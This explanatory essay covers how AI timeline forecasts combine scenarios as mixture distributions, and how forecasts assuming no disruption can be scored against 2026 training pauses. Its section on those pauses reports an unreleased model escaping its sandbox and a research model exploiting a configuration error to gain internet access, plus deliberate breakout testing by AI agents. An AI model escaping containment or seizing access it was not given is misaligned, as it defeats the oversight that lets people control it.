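# Mixtures of scenarios in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

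## Timeline forecasts, scenarios and mixtures

A timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Often the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. Because the evidence does not settle the date, forecasters spread their probability over many possible years, and some assign a share to the milestone never being reached. The forecast is the whole probability distribution, and a statement like "AGI by 2032" gives at most part of it.

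A war, a pandemic, a government ban or a long stagnation could interrupt AI development before it reaches the milestone being forecast. Forecasters can allow for this by splitting the future into scenarios, or branches, such as a baseline branch with no major shock or deliberate halt and a disruption branch with one. They give each branch a probability, called its weight, and its own distribution of arrival dates. The weighted average of these distributions is called a mixture distribution.

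### Reading a distribution

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 uses a very simple model, which estimates the number of years to go by dividing the distance AI still has to cover by the progress it makes each year. She is unsure of both quantities, so she writes down a range of plausible values for each. A computer then picks one value at random from each range, does the division and works out the year. Repeating this many times is called Monte Carlo simulation. A real exercise would use thousands of runs, but suppose she does ten and gets 2028, 2029, 2029, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036, 2041, 2055 and 2090.

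The share of runs that land in a given year is approximately the density for that year. The mode is the year with the highest density, which is 2029, with three of the ten runs. Adding up the shares from the earliest year onwards gives the cumulative probability, F(t), which is the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t. Here F(2029) is 40%, F(2031) is 50% and F(2041) is 80%. A percentile is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given level. The 10th percentile is 2028 and the 90th is 2055, and these two dates bound the 80% interval. The 50th percentile, 2031, is the median. The mean of the ten years is 2040, later than seven of the ten runs, because the run that ended in 2090 raises it so much. The same ten runs therefore give three defensible single-year forecasts, 2029, 2031 and 2040.

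Published models have the same structure with better-motivated inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their simplest model needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI now makes the company's engineers twice as fast, that the part of this speedup above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. With a doubling time of eight months, it would take 34 months. The full model has many more inputs, and its simulated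 arrival dates vary because they are similarly sensitive to those inputs.

Forecasters seldom use a model's output unadjusted. In the same August update, Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He felt both figures were too confident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Forecasters call the adjusted version their all-things-considered forecast. The adjustment nearly doubles the chance of arrival after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%.

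A distribution also means little unless it specifies the milestone being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three events that people easily confuse: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its use in widespread products; and a measurable effect on productivity, jobs or national security.

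### Timelines and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues use "takeoff" for the period after the milestone, from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. So a timeline forecast is a distribution over dates, and a takeoff forecast is a distribution over lengths of time.

A forecast can combine a late AGI date with a fast takeoff, or an early date with a slow one. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and vastly superhuman AI after twenty years of gradual improvement, while another expects AGI in 2045 and vastly superhuman AI a year later. The second forecaster expects AGI later but superhuman AI sooner, in 2046 rather than 2049. In most accounts, a fast takeoff is driven by feedback, in which AI that can do AI research speeds up the research that produces better AI. The strength of that feedback and the date it begins are separate uncertainties, and modellers can handle them separately.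 After settling his dates for the Automated Coder, Halstead adjusted the time from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave each simulated run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for that period, in case the research contains sequential steps that the model leaves out.

Forecasters can also estimate how quickly AI will spread through the economy. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of knowledge work. The post gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These estimates are compatible with almost any forecast of when AGI arrives.

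### What counts as a disruption

A disruption is an event or condition, outside the ordinary variation in research progress, that delays or prevents the milestone. The most drastic kind is a catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, which could kill or scatter the people who build AI and cut off the electricity and money they need.

War can also affect AI development more narrowly, through the supply of chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a blockade could cut AI companies off from new ones even if no laboratory were damaged.

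A deliberate pause could happen if companies agreed among themselves to slow down or if governments made them. The November 2026 essay *Quickly, There's No Time* treats such collective action as a real possibility, and its author expects that it would lengthen timelines.

Finally, stagnation may not begin at a single moment. AI has already had "winters", periods when research advances dried up, and Sarma and colleagues think the conditions for another remain plausible. They list a technical plateau, bottlenecks in compute (processing power), tighter credit, public backlash and regulatory intervention. However, they assume for most of their analysis that the current trajectory continues, and do not work out the stagnation scenario in detail.

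The categories in their list overlap. Regulatory intervention could just as well count as a pause, and a war might cause a compute bottleneck. This matters for a mixture because every possible future has to fall into exactly one branch. If a war over Taiwan led to a treaty that halted AI development, a forecaster who entered that future under both "war" and "pause" would count its probability twice. Slow progress is the hardest to place. A slight slowdown belongs in the baseline and a twenty-year standstill surely does not, but the forecaster has to decide where to draw the line between them.

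Within each kind, a delay has a different effect from a permanent end. A five-year pause may make the milestone come some years late, whereas human extinction, or a ban that every later generation upholds, means that it never comes. In a branch's distribution, a delay shifts probability to later dates, but F(t) still climbs to 100%. A permanent end makes F(t) level off below 100%, and the missing part is the never mass, the probability that AI never reaches the milestone.

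### The mixture formula

With the branches numbered 1, 2 and so on, the cumulative probability for the whole forecast is

F(t) = w1·F1(t) + w2·F2(t) + ...

where w1 is the weight of the first branch, F1(t) is the chance of arrival by date t if that branch is the true one, and the weights sum to one. Each of F1, F2 and the rest is a conditional forecast, one that holds only on a stated assumption. F itself is unconditional, since it counts every branch at its weight.

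Take two branches and one date, year X. The baseline has a weight of 75% and a 50% chance of AGI by X. The disruption branch has a weight of 25% and no chance of AGI by X. Then

F(X) = 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375.

If a forecaster gives the baseline a 75% probability and would say "50% by X" if nothing goes badly wrong, their overall forecast should be "37.5% by X", assuming the disruption branch adds no probability by then. Year X is the baseline's median but comes before the median of the whole forecast. While the disruption branch still adds nothing, the combined probability reaches 50% only when the baseline's probability reaches two thirds, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5.

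The total probability of AGI by year X depends on both the weight of each branch and the timeline within it. If the disruption branch includes short wars and brief pauses, it might have a 10% chance of AGI by X, which would raise the total to 40%. If the branch instead has no chance of AGI by X but a weight of only 10%, the total is 45%. Forecasts that agree on the probability for year X can also differ greatly about the long run. If disruption only delays AGI, the total keeps rising towards 100%, but if it ends AI development for good, the total can never pass 75%.

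It is tempting to take a shortcut and average the dates. Suppose the baseline's median is 2032 and the disruption branch's is 2060. Weighting those years by 75% and 25% gives 2039, but nothing in the formula puts the combined median there. The formula averages probabilities at each date, and the combined median is whatever date makes the total 50%. Where that date falls depends on the shape of both distributions. (Means are an exception: when every branch has a finite mean, the mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the branch means.)

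The branches of a mixture can be estimation methods or speeds of progress as well as disruptions. The August forecast from the AI Futures Project was itself a weighted mixture of three methods of estimating when coding becomes automatic, based on the speedup of engineers, AI company revenue, and the length of task that AI can complete. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) and members of the public to consider three scenarios up to 2030: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The study reported the probability each group gave each scenario, along with forecasts of economic growth within it. All the groups expected essentially no extra growth if progress was slow, and about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points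 if it was moderate. The growth forecast for rapid progress is conditional on that scenario, so getting an unconditional forecast requires weighting the forecasts for all three scenarios by their probabilities.

### How far current forecasts differ

Forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, meaning AI with the full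 range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Astral Codex Ten gives AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median of 2050 for AGI, conditional on its arriving before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes the panel's bar as AI that beats the top tenth of experts across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost.

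There is some reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower progress still. But the early dates have also been unstable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and by November he thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027.

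Most of these forecasts reach the public as a single year, without the milestone that year refers to, the spread of the distribution, or the assumption about what will not go wrong.

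## Forecasts that assume no disruption

Several of the best-known forecasts include explicit assumptions about what would not go wrong. These assumptions exclude the disruption scenario entirely, so the published dates describe only the baseline.

### The conditions

The clearest case is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed "no large-scale catastrophes" (their examples were a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), "no government or self-imposed slowdown" and "no significant supply chain disruptions". Under these assumptions, Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, and Jurkovic's were both 2027. The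 document repeats the list of assumptions for the second model but omits supply chains, so it is slightly unclear whether that model's forecast accounts for a possible blockade of Taiwan.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a looser condition. In its 2023 survey, it told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when forecasting high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a median date of 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The question about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation, had no such instruction, and the median date was 2116.

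AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098. The article mentions no condition on either date, but the previous rounds used very similar questions, so the instruction to assume no disruption probably applies to the 2042 date as well.

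In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that its forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters had thought little about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Differences between the group's April 2026 medians and its later ones could therefore reflect both changes in the forecasters' views and a change in the question. The group's November update has a somewhat narrower condition, that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development.

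These conditions do not exclude the same events:

| Event | *AI 2027* forecast (April 2025) | AI Impacts survey (2023) | AI Futures Project (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic or nuclear war | Excluded by name | Excluded if it seriously disrupts science | Unclear |
| Government slowdown | Excluded by name | Unclear | Excluded by name |
| Pause by AI companies | Excluded by name | Unclear | Excluded by implication |
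| Loss of chip supply | Excluded if significant | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recession | Not mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |

A ban on training large AI systems would leave most of human science unaffected, so one survey respondent could have excluded that scenario from their forecast while another included it. The August condition is ambiguous about a different scenario, a war that destroyed chip factories. Such a war would change what is technically feasible, so AI development afterward might still count as going "as fast as is technically feasible".

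### Geopolitics in the *AI 2027* forecast

The last row of Lifland and Jurkovic's summary table gives all-things-considered forecasts, which they describe as allowing for the two models and for "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". But the condition at the top of the page already excludes government slowdowns and serious supply disruptions, the main ways geopolitics could delay AI.

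The two statements are compatible if the row covers only milder trouble, such as a trade dispute that makes chips more expensive or a recession that makes investors cautious, though the document does not confirm this. In that row, the median is 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose three forecasters also contributed. Each median is one to three years later than the result from the same forecasters' models.

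Lifland's later explanations suggest that politics had little to do with his adjustment. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), he recalled moving his forecast from the earlier model's December 2028 to 2030 because of "unknown unknowns". He also adjusted the new model's forecast, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons for the later median were possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. The all-things-considered row is therefore best read as a conditional forecast with extra allowance for the model being wrong. Readers who take it as unconditional, as its label suggests, will probably underestimate the chance of a long delay.

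### What a reader has to add

In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) of FutureSearch objected that the *AI 2027* team had set aside the role of governments for the sake of the narrative, when it might be the most important consideration of all. In the scenario, the US government becomes heavily involved only once AI is already extremely capable and dangerous. FutureSearch expected the process to take longer, which would give the government more time to step in. Schwarz and colleagues cited the tariffs that the US government had announced the day before *AI 2027* appeared as a sign that governments could play a larger role.

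They put no number on the chance of intervention, but their argument matters for any mixture because the disruption branch should get more weight the longer the baseline takes. Suppose that each year brings a 5% chance of a disruption large enough to break the condition. The chance of at least one is 14% over three years, roughly the wait that Jurkovic expected in April 2025, and 34% over the eight years that FutureSearch expected.

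A reader can use the mixture formula to make such a forecast unconditional by supplying the probability that the condition fails within a given period and the distribution of arrival dates if it does. Lifland's median of 2030 can be read as a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year if the condition holds until then. If a reader thinks the condition has a 20% chance of failing by then, and that a superhuman coder would still have a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if it failed, the unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 43%.

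None of the three conditions has an end date, which makes them ambiguous, and the forecast depends on how they are read. The natural reading is "no disruption before the milestone arrives". Suppose AI progress is equally likely to need two years or twenty, with the same 5% yearly risk of disruption. The two-year path has a 90% chance of finishing undisturbed, and the twenty-year path has a 36% chance. Among the futures in which the milestone arrives before any disruption, 72% are therefore two-year futures. Taken literally, then, the condition selects for fast progress. The models behind the *AI 2027* forecast instead simulate progress as if disruptions did not exist, which would leave the odds in this example at fifty-fifty.

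The simple calculation assumes that disruptions occur independently of AI progress, which may well be false. Rapid progress could alarm a government into acting sooner, and early dates would then need a larger discount than the calculation gives them.

The AI Impacts survey offers a rough check on how much the missing branch could matter, because it told respondents to assume no disruption when asked about high-level machine intelligence but not when asked about full automation of labour. Expected disruption is unlikely to explain most of the gap of almost seventy years between the answers, though Grace and colleagues list it as a conceivable reason. On a straight line between the survey's 10% and 50% dates, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2037 is about 30%. Respondents gave full automation of labour only a 10% chance by that year. If the two milestones were the same and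 disruption alone made the difference, respondents must have thought a major disruption to science by 2037 about two-thirds likely if it would rule out arrival by then, and more likely still if it would not. It is hard to believe that a large body of AI researchers thought this.

Other differences between the questions probably mattered more. Respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answered about all occupations, and they may have been thinking of physical work or of businesses actually adopting the machines. Wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey too. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

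### Why forecasters condition, and what gets lost

The AI Futures Project considers a forecast of technically feasible progress more informative than an attempt to judge how likely various degrees of slowdown are. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers may know little about the non-technical factors that influence AI's path. A researcher who can judge how hard it is to automate coding has no special insight into wars or legislation. If she combines both judgements into one date, and that date passes without the predicted event, nobody can tell which judgement was wrong. Stating that a forecast assumes no disruption also lets readers apply their own view of politics without rebuilding the technical model.

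A conditional forecast is also more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. A government wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. An unconditional forecast already includes a guess about what the government will do, so its date might be reassuringly late because the forecaster expects the government to act.

The condition can get lost when other people quote the forecast. Grace and colleagues attach "if science continues undisrupted" to the 2047 date in their abstract, but Sarma and colleagues cite 2047 without the condition in a review of AGI forecasting methods. The AI Futures Project also omitted it in December 2025, when it attributed the difference between 2047 and 2116 to the definition of AGI alone. If specialists drop the condition, newspapers probably will too. A year quoted alone also hides what kind of condition the forecast depends on. The Forecasting Research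 Institute's median of 2050, for instance, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which does not exclude wars or pauses along the way.

### The 2026 pauses

Within eighteen months of the *AI 2027* forecast, AI companies had begun to slow themselves down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Anthropic paused part of its training the same month.

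OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the halt also covered internal use of the company's frontier models. More interruptions are quite possible. On 22 October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

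Read literally, the *AI 2027* condition was not met, because OpenAI imposed these pauses on itself and training slowed. Even a short pause counts, since Lifland and Jurkovic wrote "significant" before "supply chain disruptions" but not before "self-imposed slowdown". The August 2026 condition was also not met, since a company that has switched off its training runs is not going as fast as it technically could. The November condition was probably still met, because an eleven-day halt is deliberate but hardly substantial.

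The pauses may not have been disruptions. OpenAI stopped because it could not contain its agents, and if companies cannot safely run more capable systems, that is arguably a technical obstacle like any other. Halstead suggested in the August update that the "epistemics and alignment" of AI systems (roughly, whether their judgement and aims can be trusted) might become the bottleneck for automating coding. He thought such problems should already show up in the measured speedup of engineers, which would put them inside the baseline. This argument works for a short stop to repair security, but it would be hard to apply to a year-long halt that continued after the repairs were done.

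The usual rule for conditional forecasts, which is to void them if their condition fails, works poorly for forecasts that assume no disruption. A halt of a week and a half would void a forecast spanning decades, and any forecaster whose date passed would have an easy excuse. Voiding would also bias the record, because slow progress leaves more time for a disruption, and so the rule would mostly discard the futures in which early forecasts turned out wrong.

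A better rule for short pauses is to compare the length of the pause with the size of the forecast's error. A pause should only delay the milestone, so if a superhuman coder arrives on time despite one, the forecast has passed a slightly harder test than it would have without the pause. A short pause can reasonably account for a delay of eleven days, but it explains almost none of a three-year delay, and even less if a rival company was in the lead and kept training.

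When the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in August, before the September pause began, it estimated that AI progress had run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Losing eleven days in the eighteen months between the forecast and 1 October 2026 would lower that figure by about two percentage points.

Subtraction doesn't work for long halts, because some of the lost progress would be recovered quickly afterwards and nobody could say exactly how much. During a year without large training runs, for example, researchers would still have ideas and factories would still make chips. The baseline forecast then can't be scored, at least for the dates that the halt could have affected. Only the forecaster's probability that the condition would fail can still be scored, and none of these three forecasts included one.

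## Forecasts that give disruption a probability

A forecaster can also include disruption in a forecast and give it a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry in a contest on the chance of AGI by 2043 held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including robot bodies for physical work, and required the systems to be working at scale by the deadline. They put the chance at 0.4%, compared with the roughly 10% to 45% that the contest's judges had given.

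### The ten conditions

They listed ten conditions that all have to hold, and estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones hold. They also made rougher estimates of the same kind for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
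| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

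For 2043, the probabilities of the five conditions about technology and production multiply to 1.1%, and those of the five about avoiding derailment multiply to 38%. Expressed as a mixture, the forecast has a baseline branch with a weight of 38%, in which transformative AGI has a 1.1% chance of arriving by the deadline. The disruption branch has a weight of 62% and adds nothing to the total probability, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count an event as a derailment only if it pushes the milestone past the deadline.

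The estimate is therefore low mainly because of the technological conditions. If nothing could derail progress, it would rise from 0.4% to only 1.1%, whereas if the technology were certain to arrive, it would rise to 38%. The cost condition alone reduces the estimate by a factor of six, more than all five derailments combined.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They cite the election analyst Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Similarly, a world that has invented AGI probably has better tools for designing chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this and would otherwise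 have given a much lower estimate for chips and power. They also cite the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce high numbers.

### The technical estimates in 2026

The first two estimates now look low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that the algorithms would come in time because AI had struggled for years with seemingly easier tasks, such as driving, reading medical scans, walking and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. They also doubted that AI would learn fast enough, because people acquire most skills through long sequences of trial and feedback. For example, an AI chef that improves its recipe after every soufflé cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. Together, the two estimates imply a 24% chance that AI will have the algorithms and learn fast enough by 2043. Lifland and colleagues' conditional forecast already gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of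 arriving before 2028. Few forecasters expect it so early, but Todd's comparison suggests that more typical experts have expected slower progress than actually occurred.

The learning problem was still a concern in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, where Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations of current AI that he found especially plausible. He was not sure, however, that automating AI research required solving either.

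The 16% estimate for cost started from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They calculated that a system doing that much computation on 2023 hardware might cost $1 million an hour. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years, so most of the remaining cost reduction would have to come from AGI needing far less computation than a brain. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project considered trends in benchmark performance better evidence of AGI's computing needs than comparisons with the brain. It also reported that an older model that does start from the brain, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, predicted AGI in 2040 when first published. The model's median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated data on computing power and algorithms, both of which had advanced faster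 than Davidson expected.

The estimates for robots and factories are harder to judge from progress in software. A superhuman AI researcher in 2028 would not by itself meet the contest's definition, which also requires affordable physical labour and enough chips to run the systems across the economy. The 0.4% is probably too low, but much of the gap between it and the early forecasts comes from the contest's stricter milestone.

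Derailment matters more if the technical estimates should be higher. In the baseline, the chance of success is 1.1%, and the derailments lower it by less than one percentage point. If the chance were 50%, the same 62% chance of derailment would lower it by 31 points, to 19%.

### Where the derailment probabilities come from

For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended at a constant rate to 36% over fifteen years. In May 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2035 at 40%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, perhaps 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but settled on 40% for severe war of any kind because they thought a country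 close to AGI would alarm its rivals. They call this upward adjustment substantial, but the 30% and 10% figures already imply a 37% chance of at least one of the two wars if they were independent.

In this forecast, a war counts as derailing progress only if it delays transformative AGI past 2042. The forecast gives a war a 75% chance of doing so, largely because the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the advanced AI chips and an invasion of Taiwan would probably stop its exports for years. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of war gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

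A modeller could set up this branch in two ways. "Severe war" could have a weight of 40%, with AGI still arriving by the deadline in a quarter of those futures, or "war that derails AGI" could have a weight of 30%, with AGI late in all of them. Either way, the branch adds 30 percentage points to the probability that AGI is late. Giving "severe war" a weight of 40% and assuming that AGI is late in all of those futures would overstate that probability by 10 points.

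Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the smaller risks in a similar way. They estimated that a depression that slows technology happens about once in 200 years, which gives a 10% chance over twenty years, and that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline. They assigned 5% to a natural pandemic and 5% to an engineered one.

Regulation has as large an effect on the forecast as war, but much less evidence behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess a 30% chance that people will stall AGI, citing other technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes. They guess a further 10% chance that early AGIs will cause a delay, for example by warning people about the dangers of going further. Neither guess can be based on historical frequencies, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop AGI.

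The total also depends on how the risks overlap. Multiplying the five probabilities is correct if each assumes that the events listed above it did not derail progress. If they are stand-alone estimates, and disasters tend to come together, the total should be below 62%. For instance, a pandemic could cause a depression, which could make a war more likely. In the extreme case, where all derailments fall within the same 30% of futures, the total is 30%.

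A forecaster can't estimate the probability of an outcome by counting the scenarios that lead to it. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe twenty futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which might suggest a neutral starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9%. They acknowledge that a list of twenty futures with it and two without would have suggested 91%. Splitting disruption into war, pandemic, blockade, recession and regulation doesn't make it more likely, though it may well make it feel more likely.

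### What the probabilities are conditional on

Critics have objected that the paper orders its conditions inconsistently. The table gives each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. But if the algorithms, cheap computation, robots, chips and power stations all exist by 2043, transformative AGI has essentially arrived, and a war can no longer prevent it. On a strict reading, the chance of derailment should therefore be close to zero.

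Multiplying the probabilities works if the conditions are read differently. The first five would give the probability that transformative AGI arrives by 2043 if nothing derails it, and the last five would give the probability that nothing derails it in a world that is otherwise on track. The chapter on war supports this reading, since it estimates the risk "conditional on being on a trajectory to transformative AGI". It also explains how the existence of AGI can make war more likely in a forecast where war delays AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect expensive or limited AGI to come years before cheap, widespread AGI, and rivals could react in the meantime.

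Some of the estimates fit this reading badly. The risk from Taiwan reflects how concentrated chip production was when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, but a world on track to expand production massively might have built many of its new factories elsewhere. A war over Taiwan would then do less damage, and 30% would be too high. Regulation also appears twice, once as its own condition and again as an obstacle to expanding chips and power, where they mention that strict AI rules might confine the new power stations to the United States. In a footnote they accept that a different order may make more sense in places, and say that changing the order would affect their 2100 estimates more than those for 2043.

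The model is also one-sided, because shocks can only delay AGI. An arms race between governments could speed it up, as could an expensive early AGI that makes breakthroughs in chip design. The starting probability is so low that even a small chance of such a shock would change the forecast substantially. If a shock had a 3% chance of bringing transformative AGI before the deadline in futures not already on track for it, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 3.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it unlikely that early AI would speed up the remaining steps so much, since steam engines, electricity and computers all helped to improve themselves and still took decades to transform the economy.

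### From a deadline to a yearly risk

The 62% chance of derailment applies only to transformative AGI arriving by 2043, and is not the probability that it never arrives. A war that delays it from 2041 to 2048 counts as a derailment. For 2100, the derailment estimates combine to a total risk of only 28%, even though the longer period leaves more time for disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that a war or pandemic could halt AI development for decades and still leave time for it to recover before 2100. Only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would matter on that timescale.

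The 62% figure also does not apply to an earlier date, because it is the risk over twenty years. Spread evenly, that risk is just under 5% a year, or 22% over five years. A forecaster who expects AGI in five years but uses the 62% figure is therefore assuming nearly three times the risk of disruption that the yearly rate implies.

Early arrivals also have more slack before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could easily push it past the deadline. A project on track for 2031 would still arrive several years before it after the same delay. They advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce their derailment estimates substantially.

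The yearly rate can also vary. The Metaculus forecasts from May 2023 put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at 5% by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. If there is no invasion by 2025, they imply a risk of almost 6% a year until 2030 and a little over 3% a year from then until 2035. A forecast for 2030 would therefore miss less of the danger than a constant rate suggests.

### Competing risks

A competing-risks calculation treats AGI and disruption as two events that could each happen first. The chance that AGI arrives undisturbed in a particular year is

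(chance that the baseline date is that year) × (chance of no disruption before then).

Adding this up over all years gives the probability that AGI comes first. The remaining probability is the weight of the disruption branch, so this weight is an output of the calculation and depends on how early AGI arrives in the baseline.

The ten simulated dates from the first section ran from 2028 to 2090, with a median of 2031. If the chance of a disruption is just under 5% a year, a run that reaches the milestone in 2028 has a 91% chance of getting through the two years before then without one. A run that reaches it in 2041 has to get through fifteen years, and its chance is 48%. The table compares the result of using this yearly chance with that of using a fixed 62% weight, counting only arrivals that come before any disruption.

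| Milestone reached by | No disruption possible | Fixed weight of 62% | Competing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| 2033 | 60% | 23% | 50% |
| 2041 | 80% | 30% | 61% |
| 2090 | 100% | 38% | 64% |

The fixed weight removes more than half the probability of arrival by 2029, although a disruption has had only three years to happen. The competing-risks method removes only an eighth. It also lowers the total weight of disruption from 62% to 36%, because most of these runs finish early.

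The modeller also has to decide what follows a disruption. In a simulation, each run can draw a baseline date, the date of the first disruption and the length of the delay. If the baseline date is 2033 and a war in 2030 stops progress for six years, the milestone moves to 2039. A disruption after the baseline date changes nothing, but if a permanent one comes before it, the run never reaches the milestone.

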